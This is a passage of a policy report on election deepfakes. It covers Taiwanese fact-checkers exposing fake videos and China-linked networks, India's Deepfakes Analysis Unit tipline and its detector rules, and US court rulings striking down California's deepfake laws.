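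### The 23-second video of Puma Shen

Fact Link's best-known check of the 2026 campaign concerned another fake of Puma Shen. In a 23-second video, a man who resembles Shen breathes out white smoke and stares blankly. Accounts shared it with a caption claiming it was old footage of Shen taking drugs. On 8 November, three weeks before the vote, Radio Free Asia explained in *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) how Fact Link had established that the video was fake.

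| Step | Finding | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the clip | The man doesn't look much like Shen | People |
| Look for the source footage | A Chinese influencer had posted a video of himself inhaling something and looking dazed | People, usually helped by image search |
| Compare the two videos | The background and small details are identical, but the face is different | People |
| Test for synthesis | AI had generated part of the circulating clip | Software and an expert to interpret it |
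| Examine the accounts that spread it first | Several were not credible | People |

Ma told the station that the maker had swapped the face and then used AI for small adjustments. The expert was Hsu, who had moved to National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University after examining the Lai video.

Neither the comparison nor the software would have been enough alone. Identical backgrounds show that one video came from the other, or both from a third, but not which came first, so someone determined to believe the story could say that the influencer's version was the altered one. A detector's finding of partial synthesis is also ambiguous, because sharpening a blurry but genuine recording with AI can leave traces in the picture. Together, the two findings left Fact Link with few innocent explanations. The date the influencer posted the original would be a further check.

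The accounts that spread the clip are weaker evidence. One had posted malicious deepfakes before, one was located in China, and one posted only AI political memes. Fact Link judged a Threads account inauthentic because the Instagram account of the same name had no followers, though some real people have none either. These are good reasons to distrust the people who spread the clip, but they don't identify who made it.

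Fact Link's best step would fail on a clip like Venn's, because a cloned voice reading an invented script, unlike a face swap, leaves no source footage to find. There is also some risk in two organisations turning to the same researcher, because a systematic error in Hsu's software would affect both opinions.

### The network behind the clips

The drug video was one of many that BBC Verify, the British broadcaster's fact-checking team, investigated with The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese news outlet. They found that a network linked to China had published more than 500 fake videos against the ruling DPP within a year, according to a summary by 洪 (2026), *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, published three days before the vote. Most of the videos carried a "noxparable" watermark or came from accounts with that name. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than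 half of them in the last four months before the election.

The videos claimed that President Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, and they showed him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. They also revived an old rumour that former president Tsai Ing-wen had faked a doctorate. But they flattered some candidates of the opposition KMT, and one featured a made-up classroom fight between Shen and a KMT candidate, Ko Chih-en.

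The police procedure would have missed nearly all of this. Neither Lai nor Tsai was running, so neither could apply. KMT candidates had little reason to complain about videos that made them look good. Some of the mockery might not have met the legal definition, since few viewers would believe that the president had taken a job at McDonald's. Shen could apply, but each report would have covered a single clip. Someone has to collect and compare hundreds of videos to notice a shared watermark, a common target and a surge in views before polling day.

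Investigators outside the government can also investigate false videos that involve no politician. In April 2026 a police officer in Tainan died after a student's scooter hit him from behind and a bus then ran over him. The student received a flood of abuse over a video that appeared to show the student inspecting the scooter and ignoring the injured man. According to Newtalk, the Taiwan FactCheck Center found that someone had altered the footage with AI. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations, then traced it to a suspected source, a Chinese content farm called Borderless. In their own investigation, BBC Verify and The Reporter linked some of the accounts they examined to a company of the same name.

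The evidence that these networks are Chinese is good but not conclusive. Some accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters, which people there don't normally write, and many gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Posting was concentrated in office hours, which suggests paid staff but is little help in locating them, because Taipei and Beijing share a time zone. The case against Borderless also relies partly on an earlier accusation by Taiwan's National Security Bureau, so the outside investigators were not fully independent of the state.

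Careless mistakes sometimes reveal that a post was made with AI. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a Chinese content-farm post that still contained part of an AI prompt asking for an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the prompt within two minutes, but researchers led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history, without using an AI detector.

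Outsiders still cannot see the records that platforms and police hold. Jao reports that when Meta exposed a different Chinese network, it could see that the network had spent $15,000 on advertisements in three currencies. In another case, 林 reports, accounts spread sexual images that supposedly showed a candidate, and police traced the accounts to internet addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore. Even those addresses may show only where the senders rented a connection.

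The government also had more direct access to Meta. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that officials flagged nearly 2,700 suspected accounts, and according to 洪, Meta removed all of them. It is unclear how many of these accounts overlapped with the network in the BBC investigation. Fact-checkers and journalists can map such a network in public, but they depend on others to shut it down.

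### Old footage and false captions

Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*, written less than a month before the January 2024 presidential election, found that cheapfakes, rather than deepfakes, were still the most common kind of misleading audio or video. An old clip alleging a rigged count had returned with a slightly different claim. Other posts attached real documents to unrelated stories.

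One deepfake of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping started as a joke. An account that regularly mocked Xi used altered footage from 2018 to make him appear to tell Taiwanese voters not to "mess up the voting". Other users then tried to mislead voters about whom Beijing favoured by adding text saying that Xi supported the opposition candidates.

More AI videos appeared in the final weeks. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, describes one in which the American congressman Rob Wittman seemed to endorse Lai. The Center found the original, a 2022 interview with a local television station in which Wittman discussed the war in Ukraine. Li points out that such a clip is hard for Taiwanese viewers to judge because few know how Wittman sounds or what he would be likely to say.

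Another video accused Lai of having mistresses. The Center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it, and 98 of them had first posted between September and December 2022, more than a year before the vote. The accounts used profile pictures copied from other people. But the Center judged at the time that the AI videos these fake accounts promoted had little influence.

AI played an even smaller part in the recall votes of July 2025, when voters decided whether to remove a group of KMT legislators. Li (2025), in *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese "Great Recall" Vote*, examined claims that spread from mid-June to late July. Most were text, and most were about voting procedure. Some posts accused KMT local governments of moving polling stations to confuse supporters of the recall, while others accused the DPP of moving them to discourage opponents.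 Some stations had moved, but only because officials had too little time to book the usual places. Two widely shared fake videos used old campaign footage of Tsai and of the KMT politician Han Kuo-yu, which anyone with basic editing software could have recut.

Fact Link reached a more worrying conclusion about the same campaign. According to TaiwanPlus, Fact Link found that someone had used generative AI for an influence operation against the recall campaigners, and argued that such operations are more dangerous than disinformation and harder to debunk. Both findings can be true because Li counted only false claims, and he noted that AI propaganda can use accurate facts. If an operation invents a hundred citizens who all express the same sincere-sounding opinion, fact-checkers have no claim to disprove. The Center's counts are therefore a fair guide to the falsehoods it examined, but they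 could miss a large AI campaign altogether.

### Reach and delay

There is little evidence that the checks change what voters believe. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* reports that people credit Taiwan's fact-checkers with reducing the impact of false information, but gives no measurement. Taiwan's foreign ministry also paid for the author's trip. The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* warned in 2024 that China would probably improve its tactics and use them on "more divided and less resilient electorates". This implies Taiwan coped fairly well, though fact-checking is only one possible reason.

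The audiences are also hard to compare. Cofacts publishes visit counts, and its entry on the informant video shows none in the past 31 days, which is unsurprising for a rumour from 2023. A useful comparison would need the number of people who saw the reply in the week when the video was spreading, and how many of them had seen the video. The second number is harder to get, but it matters because people who read a check without having seen the fake learn something but have no mistake to correct.

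Speed is the more obvious weakness. Tim Niven, deputy head of Doublethink Lab, told Melbourne Asia Review that fact-checking is reactive because it begins after a falsehood has spread. Niven would put more effort into long-term communication that answers broad narratives, such as the idea that democracy is chaos, but concedes that reaching people outside their usual circles is very hard. The Center found that a user could make a decent AI film in under 30 minutes with readily available software, while finding the influencer's video and consulting Hsu presumably took much longer.

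Investigations of whole networks are slower still. The BBC findings appeared in the last week of the campaign. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's results on 4 December, six days after the vote. Posts from 100 of the suspect accounts had received more than 25 million views. Findings published after the vote can help Meta and the police prepare for the next election, but they come too late to inform voters in the current one.

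Fact-checkers could act sooner if a platform or the state gave their verdicts some force. Taiwan's government proposed a law on digital platforms in 2022, modelled on the European Union's, but withdrew it after the public objected that it could lead to censorship. In *Deciding What's True*, a law thesis at National Chengchi University, Liu (2026) examined whether the draft was constitutional and warned that the government and fact-checkers were growing closer. A state subsidy would make fact-checkers less dependent on Google, Meta and TikTok, but it would raise the same problem, because a cabinet minister might then be able to threaten the budget of an organisation that had just confirmed that an embarrassing recording was genuine.

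### Accusations of partisanship

Liu lists the main disputes about fact-checkers: who funds them, who controls their staffing, whether they choose topics and apply standards neutrally, and whether corrections work. Neutrality is especially hard to demonstrate in Taiwan, because exposing Chinese fakes often means defending the DPP, however carefully the fact-checkers work.

Personal connections make the suspicion worse. Shen chaired Doublethink Lab before entering politics. In March 2023, when Shen was still an academic, the Center's foundation invited Shen to speak about disinformation after a film screening. Neither connection affects the evidence in the drug video, since anyone can compare the two backgrounds. But a KMT supporter who read only the verdict and later learned of these connections could reasonably feel misled. Organisations that check clips of a former colleague or guest should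 disclose the connection at the top of the check.

The best reply to the accusation is the Center's record of checking material whichever side it favoured. The Center exposed the fake recording of Ko Wen-je, who ran against the DPP in 2024, and rejected rumours against both camps in its recall analysis. Li's *Artificial Applause* examined AI-generated YouTube videos that praised Taiwan, criticised China and reported events that never happened. A checker working for Taiwan's government would have had little reason to examine them.

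Examples like these can't rule out bias in the choice of what to check. A fact-checker could be right in every published verdict and still examine ten fakes of DPP politicians for every one of a KMT politician. Outsiders can't measure this bias from the published checks because they don't see the requests the staff turned down. Cofacts is easier to test because its database also shows unanswered messages, so a researcher could compare reply rates for messages attacking each party.

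## India: the Deepfakes Analysis Unit and its public tipline

The Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA), a coalition of fact-checkers, publishers and technology groups, set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit to run a WhatsApp tipline that passes suspicious clips to specialists. Cofacts, a similar service for LINE users in Taiwan, relies on volunteers instead. According to ThePrint, the alliance chose 25 March 2024 as the opening date, less than four weeks before voting began in India's general election. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, backed the project. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) lists the project's aims as detection, prevention, reporting and public awareness.

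NewsDrum's *Misinformation Combat Alliance to help curb spread of misinformation* reports that ten organisations founded the alliance. They included the fact-checkers Factly, Newschecker and Vishvas News, and the technology group Tattle, which later wrote the tipline's software. Unlike the officials who send removal notices, the unit cannot make anyone remove anything, so it has to rely on its published reasons.

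### From a forwarded clip to a published verdict

If Mara Venn's province were in India, someone in one of the messaging groups could forward the restaurant recording to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline. A chatbot would take the file and offer short lessons on recognising synthetic media, in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. According to the unit's public code pages, the software can also search for and group similar files, which should help staff recognise a clip they have already examined.

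In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Pamposh Raina, describes how staff handle a submitted clip. They review the file, and if they suspect any use of AI, they run it through several detectors, some free and others available through partnerships. When at least three detectors indicate AI manipulation, the unit asks outside forensic experts for an opinion. It then writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the clip.

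The unit also shares its analysis with fact-checkers at 12 media organisations and includes their articles in its replies. Raina describes its mandate as "to verify and not fact-check". In Venn's case, the unit would try to find out whether someone had cloned her voice, while a fact-checker would call the restaurant and ask who had eaten there.

Raina does not specify how many detectors the unit runs on each clip, and the effect of the three-detector rule depends heavily on that number. Suppose, for illustration, that each detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and that the detectors make their errors independently.

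| Detectors run | Fakes sent to the experts | Genuine clips sent to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 7% |

With three detectors, the experts would see almost no genuine clips, but they would also see only half of the fakes. With ten, they would see nearly every fake and about one genuine clip in 14. The experts can correct a false alarm but not a missed fake, because it never reaches them. Real detectors tend to fail on the same files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table implies.

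AI-generated speech is the most likely to go undetected. Raina says detectors sometimes fail to identify it, especially when someone has mixed in music or background noise, and Venn's clip has restaurant noise in the background. Rakesh Dubbudu, the founder of Factly, says in an article carried by Magzter that existing detectors cannot conclusively prove that a clip shorter than 10 seconds is synthetic.

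The unit has since added another audio detector, from Aurigin.ai. Thomé, in *Aurigin.ai joins forces with MCA India’s Deepfakes Analysis Unit to combat misinformation*, promises faster and more reliable analysis but gives no error rate in any Indian language. If two detectors flagged Venn's clip and the rest did not, the rule would not cover the case, and the unit's staff would have to decide what to do. They could reasonably call the clip undetermined, but telling the user that it had passed would be a mistake.

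### Four overlapping categories

The unit sorts what it finds into four categories, which its *Who are we?* calls "living definitions". AI-generated content depicts something that never happened and may or may not mislead people. Manipulated or altered media covers edits, made with or without AI, that create a false or potentially misleading story. A deepfake is a fictional depiction of a living, dead or invented person. A cheapfake is media made with simpler tools, sometimes with limited use of AI.

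A single clip can fit several of these categories. One example is real footage of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it. The unit's published definition of a deepfake includes cloned audio that has people saying things they did not say, but Raina counts many videos with AI voices and no AI pictures as cheapfakes. Under the definitions used for the other countries, such a clip is a deepfake.

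None of the four categories covers genuine or undetermined clips, although Raina says the unit's reports identify content as either synthetic or authentic. If the unit published no findings that clips were authentic, the tipline would do nothing to counter the liar's dividend.

### What people sent in 2024

Raina reports that the tipline received and reviewed "hundreds" of different audio and video files, mostly videos, but gives neither an exact total nor the share that was AI-made. Arunn, Singh and colleagues write in *Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* that the unit observed that almost a third of what it received concerned the election. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the unit received at most about 330 election clips, in a country with 870 million internet users.

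Raina told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that most of the material used simple methods rather than AI, according to its article in BusinessWorld, *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Raina saw more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes, as well as many ordinary edits with an AI voice added.

Other counts from the same election support this. BOOM, a fact-checker in the alliance, broke down its own work in *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024). The Shakti collective, a larger network of newsrooms, published its figure in the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024).

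| Source | What it covers | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob | BOOM's 258 election fact-checks, March to May | 12, or about 5% (9 voice clones and 3 deepfakes) |
| Forum on Information and Democracy | Material that Shakti's members fact-checked | 2% |
| Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher, in BusinessWorld | Content that Garimella's team had seen | "Maybe 1%" |

These figures are not independent, because BOOM was also part of Shakti. Fact-checkers also choose claims they can disprove, so a convincing fake with no findable original might not appear in any count. Still, to overtake simple editing, AI content would have to be many times more common than these counts suggest. In BOOM's sample, 111 of the 258 fact-checks concerned old or unrelated footage presented as new.

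The best-known cheapfake appeared to show Home Minister Amit Shah promising to scrap the quotas that reserve places for disadvantaged castes. BOOM found the original speech, from a 2023 state campaign, in which Shah promised to end a quota for Muslims in Telangana. The unit's detectors are no use on such a clip, though the unit can still send the user an article by a partner that has checked it.

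Voice clones were cheap to make and easy to add to existing pictures. Days before Delhi voted, two videos combined fake graphics with the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to show a local candidate ahead in the polls. Another clip was an invented phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and a popular YouTuber. It had no pictures of the speakers to inspect, and BOOM used two detectors, Itisaar and Contrails, to conclude that it was synthetic.

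Video deepfakes may have been rarer because the tools worked poorly in Indian languages. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur developed Itisaar, expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but got about 800 to 1,000. He said most deepfake research had concentrated on English, and few people could afford to build good fakes in Hindi or smaller languages. That obstacle was likely to shrink as generators improved.

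Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, said social media companies had put their money into debunking deepfakes when they "should have researched the market better". This is a fair criticism of a project that Meta promoted as a defence against AI. But nobody knew in March 2024 what the tipline would receive, and its reports helped to show that the fear of deepfakes was exaggerated.

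### Shakti, and the trouble with forwarded messages

Shakti spent its money on distribution. DataLEADS, a media and technology company in New Delhi, ran the project with support from the Google News Initiative. Google's *Partnering with news publishers and fact checkers to tackle misinformation* describes a project that would run until the election ended, with a common repository of fact-checks for publishers to use. Its partners included the alliance, BOOM, The Quint, Factly, Vishvas News and Newschecker.

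More than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms took part in the fact-checking collective, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy, which wrote its analysis with DataLEADS. DataLEADS founder Syed Nazakat put the number of journalists at more than 260 in GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India's National Elections*, and Poynter reports that 67 news organisations set up temporary fact-checking units. By any of these counts, the collective was much larger than the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's network of 12 partners.

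The unit could get a forensic opinion on a difficult recording, while Shakti could translate a finished fact-check into regional languages and get it into newspapers that people already read. The two projects shared some members, and their skills also overlapped because Shakti's members could consult outside deepfake experts. But Shakti ended with the election, so someone else would have had to examine a voice clone that surfaced in a state race a year later.

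Neither project could follow a clip through WhatsApp. Garimella estimates that fact-checkers had already checked 40% of the viral content people were forwarding, many times over, and that it kept spreading because the app has almost no moderation. The unit sends its report to the person who asked and publishes it on its website and WhatsApp channel. Otherwise, group members see it only if somebody posts it in the group, and the person who asked may be the most sceptical member.

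The volume looks manageable by comparison. Even 1,000 files between the tipline's opening and the results on 4 June would have averaged about 14 a day, few enough for people to review each one. The low volume also means that the unit depended on what a tiny, self-selected part of the public thought worth sending, so it would never have received a clip that nobody doubted.

Raina gives no typical turnaround time. A case that needs three detectors, an outside opinion and a written report will probably take longer than a rumour takes to spread, and Venn's voters have only three days. The unit could partly solve this by publishing a notice that a clip is under examination, as long as the notice did not hint at the result.

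### Since the general election

The tipline still appeared to be running in 2026. The alliance, now called the Trusted Information Alliance, still invites the public on its homepage to report suspected deepfakes to the unit. In March 2026, Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) described the unit as a working tipline and explained how Tattle had organised its records into a single dataset for public release. The unit has also worked beyond India, for example by examining the protest clip for VERA Files in the Philippines.

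The tipline's work has since shifted towards fraud. According to Arunn and colleagues, one of the unit's quarterly reports found that most of the AI-manipulated media it received used famous people to promote fake gaming apps and financial platforms. *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*, from the exam-preparation site Vajiram & Ravi, says the unit told a government committee on deepfakes that AI scams rose after the election and that deepfakes targeted women during it. Handling fraud between elections at least keeps the tipline's staff in practice.

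It is unclear how many clips the unit handled during the 2025 Bihar election or the state elections of spring 2026, but AI-generated content was more common by then. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025 (20.5%) involved AI-generated content, more than double the share in 2024. BOOM's *Deepfake Tracker* lists 102 video claims and 89 voice claims, so cloned voices no longer outnumber videos as they did in the 2024 election. Alt News' *Year in review* (2026), from outside the alliance, also reports that AI greatly increased disinformation in 2025.

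The Quint's team belongs to the alliance, but it found 19 unlabelled AI videos before the spring elections through its own search. Journalists who search social media can find fakes that nobody has reported to the tipline. The tipline is also limited by language. Of the four languages Raina listed in 2024, only Tamil is the main language of any of the four large states that voted in spring 2026. Partners can translate a clip in Bengali, Malayalam or Assamese, but fewer people will probably contact a chatbot that doesn't use their language.

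### How independent the unit is

Meta supported the launch, and the unit's homepage lists it as a supporter. It is unclear how much Meta pays or until when. Meta also owns the app people use to submit clips, and it pays some members of the alliance to rate posts. It could therefore hurt the unit in several ways, even if it has never tried to influence a verdict.

The unit judges files, not the companies that host them, so its verdicts rarely test its independence from Meta. It is unclear whether the unit has ever ruled on Meta's own actions. Others have judged Meta's conduct. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that many fact-checked videos on Facebook carried the wrong warning label or none. For example, a doctored clip in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi seemed to support a rival party was labeled "Partly False" instead of "Altered". *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated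 AI Landscape* (2025), published on the opinion site Countercurrents, describes serious lapses in Meta's moderation of inflammatory political ads, some with AI images of burning religious sites.

The Trusted Information Alliance has been willing to criticise Meta, its backer. In December 2025 it told Meta's Oversight Board, in *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), that user-written notes alone were not enough for India. Its members had a financial interest in that argument, since notes would replace their paid work. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and accused fact-checkers of being "too politically biased", according to Indicator's *2025 the year tech embraced fakeness*.

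If Meta stopped paying, the software would survive because Tattle published the code for anyone to reuse. The dataset could survive too. But a successor would still need money for reviewers, access to detectors, willing experts and a WhatsApp account. A safer arrangement would split the cost among several funders and disclose how much each contributes.

Political capture is a separate worry. In April 2023, a year before the tipline opened, the alliance offered to act as a self-regulatory body that would check facts for platforms. The Hindu's *Indian fact checking network focuses on fake news on ruling party, government* (2023) reports that under this plan the alliance would have left claims about the central government to the government's own fact-checkers. Of 142 articles that members published in one week, The Hindu found that 28 dealt with fakes that hurt the government, the ruling BJP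 or its parent movement, and 17 with fakes that targeted the opposition.

That difference doesn't prove bias, since more fakes may have targeted the government that week. BOOM's record from the 2024 campaign looks balanced, with 18 fact-checks of false claims aimed at the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and 17 that focused on Modi. BOOM also named verified BJP accounts as a source of misinformation in at least 11 cases, compared with six for the Congress party. But Alt News, which often documents hate speech by politicians, has stayed outside the alliance. "I don't trust them," Sinha told The Hindu, complaining that some members were friendly to the establishment.

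The alliance later adopted a code that commits fact-checkers to non-partisanship and to explaining their methods, MediaNews4U reports. Tipline staff also have less freedom to choose their subjects than newsroom staff do. They could still favour one party by taking longer over some clips or declining to publish a report, and outsiders could check for this only if they had a log of every submission with its date and outcome.

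The unit selects its own detectors, which is better than having Meta or a ministry choose them, but it is less clear how it would find out if it had chosen badly. Detector companies gain publicity from partnering with the unit, and Aurigin.ai's announcement includes an endorsement from Raina. Voters would benefit more from the unit running a blind test on clips whose origin it already knew, and publishing the results for each tool and language, than from more partnerships.

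Some consequences of the unit's verdicts are also hidden from the public. Raina says that the unit's reports led ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software, to ban a series of users who had spread misinformation. This is an achievement because it targets the people making the clips, not just one copy of a clip. But a banned user would have to appeal to ElevenLabs and would need to know what evidence the unit had supplied.

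People who dispute a published verdict can email the unit or use its contact form. Its homepage describes no appeal procedure and no deadline for corrections. Venn, or the waiter who recorded her, would need an answer before Sunday, with no assurance that anyone would read the message in time. The unit should also send corrections to everyone who received the original report through the tipline, which would be easy because it has already replied to them on WhatsApp.

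Disagreement among experts is a harder version of the same problem. Raina's account gives a rule for how many detectors must agree, but none for when one forensic laboratory calls a recording cloned and another calls it genuine. Tattle says that contradictory results from detection tools made some of the unit's records difficult to classify. When experts disagree, the unit should publish both opinions and call the clip undetermined, because picking the more confident expert would hide the doubt from voters. The unit's dataset could show how often results conflict, provided the public version keeps each tool's result alongside the final verdict.

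## The United States: courts, federal agencies and the limits on a state operator

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The next day the state attorney general's office announced that the message appeared to be artificially generated. American officials have rarely come closer to ruling on whether campaign media is authentic, and they could act because the call tried to stop people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

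No American public body routinely examines clips of candidates. States and counties run elections, and their officials mostly speak about their own procedures. The Federal Election Commission regulates campaign money. In September 2024 it declined to write rules for AI and said only that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign applies whatever the technology. It needs four votes to act, and by May 2025 departures had left it with fewer than four members. There was still no federal regulation of AI campaign ads when Dale Leal (2026) reported on their use in the 2026 campaign in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

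The First Amendment is the deeper obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, and held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. But the First Amendment mainly restricts what a government does with a verdict on a clip's authenticity. Officials may publish their own opinions, so a public laboratory would probably be lawful if it examined clips and announced its findings but had no power to punish anyone or remove content. Legislators concerned about deepfakes chose to regulate speech instead, and most of the litigation has been over those laws.

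### California's AB 2839 and the right to sue

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X, which he owns. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills intended to outlaw them. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says in its case history, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that its lawyers sued within minutes.

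The first law, AB 2839, took effect immediately. It covered audio or video that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The clip also had to be likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Officials and anyone who received such a clip could ask a court to stop its distribution. Recipients could also seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer that it had been manipulated.

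Judge John Mendez suspended the law on 2 October 2024 and blocked it permanently on 29 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives his reasons. The law applied only to damaging clips on certain topics, so a fake that flattered a candidate was legal. It also let candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer but banned other people from posting them. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that draw such distinctions, so the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive means of serving it.

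California met the first half of this test. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the Biden robocall and the state's expert, who said deepfakes could change voters' behaviour and keep some people from voting. According to a later appeal brief, the plaintiffs' expert had called the fear speculative and the measured effects small or insignificant. Mendez did not need that argument to rule against the state, because the law failed the second half of the test, which concerns the means the state chose.

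The state had compared AB 2839 to long-standing laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that defamation law lets the injured person sue over actual harm, whereas AB 2839 let almost anyone sue over harm that was only "reasonably likely". Fraud requires that someone rely on the lie and be harmed by it, and AB 2839 required neither. The state said that satire was safe because it does not claim to be authentic. But its lawyers had argued earlier that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, and at a later hearing they would not say whether the law covered it. Mendez treated that as proof that the law was too vague for citizens to follow.

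Mendez also rejected the disclaimer requirement for satire. The disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". Removing the size requirement would not have saved the rule, because the law would then have required labels on comedy but not on some fakes made to deceive.

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. The state could punish false statements about when, where or how to vote, or falsehoods that actually intimidate voters. It could let only the injured candidate sue, which resembles Taiwan's rule, though Taiwan also requires a police report. Mendez also thought the state could pay for public education or set up committees to combat deceptive content. So the ruling leaves room for a public operator that answers false clips with information.

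The opinion is weakest on speed. Mendez pointed to lawsuits for defamation and breach of privacy as existing remedies, but such a case can take years, and Mara Venn has three days. For quicker help, the opinion relied on evidence that X's user-written Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already "scalable solutions". Most chatbots failed the Brennan Center's tests, so Grok may be a poor remedy. But California had the burden of proof, and it offered little evidence that it had tried anything milder first.

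The injunction protects only Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. Anyone else California sued under AB 2839 would have to fight the case and could cite Mendez's opinion, which would be a strong argument but not binding. In January 2026 a federal court in Hawaii ruled for The Babylon Bee in its challenge to a similar state law.

### California's AB 2655 and Section 230

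The second law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election media, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the material within 72 hours if it met the law's definition. The removal duty ran from 120 days before an election until polling day, and for some material until 60 days afterwards. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order removal, as could the attorney general and local prosecutors.

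If Venn had been running in California and had reported the recording at 9 a.m. on Friday, the platform would have had to answer her by 9 p.m. on Saturday. The removal deadline would have been 9 a.m. on Monday, the day after the vote. In an urgent case, she could have gone to court once the answer was late or unsatisfactory. Unlike in Taiwan, nobody would have examined the recording on the state's behalf, so the platform would have had to decide whether Venn had spoken the words.

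Section 230, a federal law of 1996, blocked this arrangement. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. India's safe harbour, by contrast, depends on obeying removal notices. Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that every part of AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers, because removing a post is a publisher's function, adding a label is a form of editing, and the reporting system existed only to serve those two duties. The reporting duty also conflicted with a separate clause of Section 230 that protects companies that provide tools for restricting content. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives.

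One California legislative committee report had warned of a likely challenge under Section 230, and another had acknowledged how hard it would be for platforms to learn what every candidate had said or done. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written by a conservative legal group for the law's opponents, cites these reports. It also reports the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that platforms would block lawful speech to be safe. As with India's fact-check rule, platforms faced legal risk only for leaving a post up.

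*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) says that users post about 170 billion times a year on X and that the company received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, but only a tiny fraction of those posts and reports would have concerned Californian deepfakes. Mendez also accepted that at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026. X's breakdown of that number includes 57 county clerks and 482 city clerks, who run elections and whom the law covers separately. Without them, the list comes to 328 candidates. That is a minimum, since it assumes two candidates for each office, but a company the size of X could probably keep track of them. The opponents had a better objection to the law's failure to define "elected official", a term that might have covered hundreds of thousands of people across the country.

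California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief the following January. X quotes and disputes the state's three main arguments. One is that the law leaves platforms no discretion over reported deepfakes, so they would not be acting as publishers when they complied. X replies that Section 230 exists to stop states from taking that discretion away, and that someone at the company must still decide whether a clip fits the definition. Another of the state's arguments is that the platforms' duty is simply to obey the law. X replies that every statute creates such a duty, so the argument would make Section 230 meaningless.

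California's best argument is that AB 2655 requires platforms only to respond to reports, not to search for deepfakes. The appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, did emphasise the burden of monitoring in some earlier decisions. But it has also repeatedly described a decision to remove a user's post as publishing, and AB 2655 required platforms to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down. California's appeal is therefore difficult. Lin reported that it was still undecided on 1 October 2026.

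In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce AB 2655, a law written for platforms, against any of them, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeal court sets the judgment aside. California would then have to answer the claim that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, which Mendez did not decide. AB 2655 and AB 2839 define deceptive content in nearly the same words, so Mendez's view of AB 2839 is a fair guide to how a court would decide that claim.

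### Minnesota, and the laws that survive

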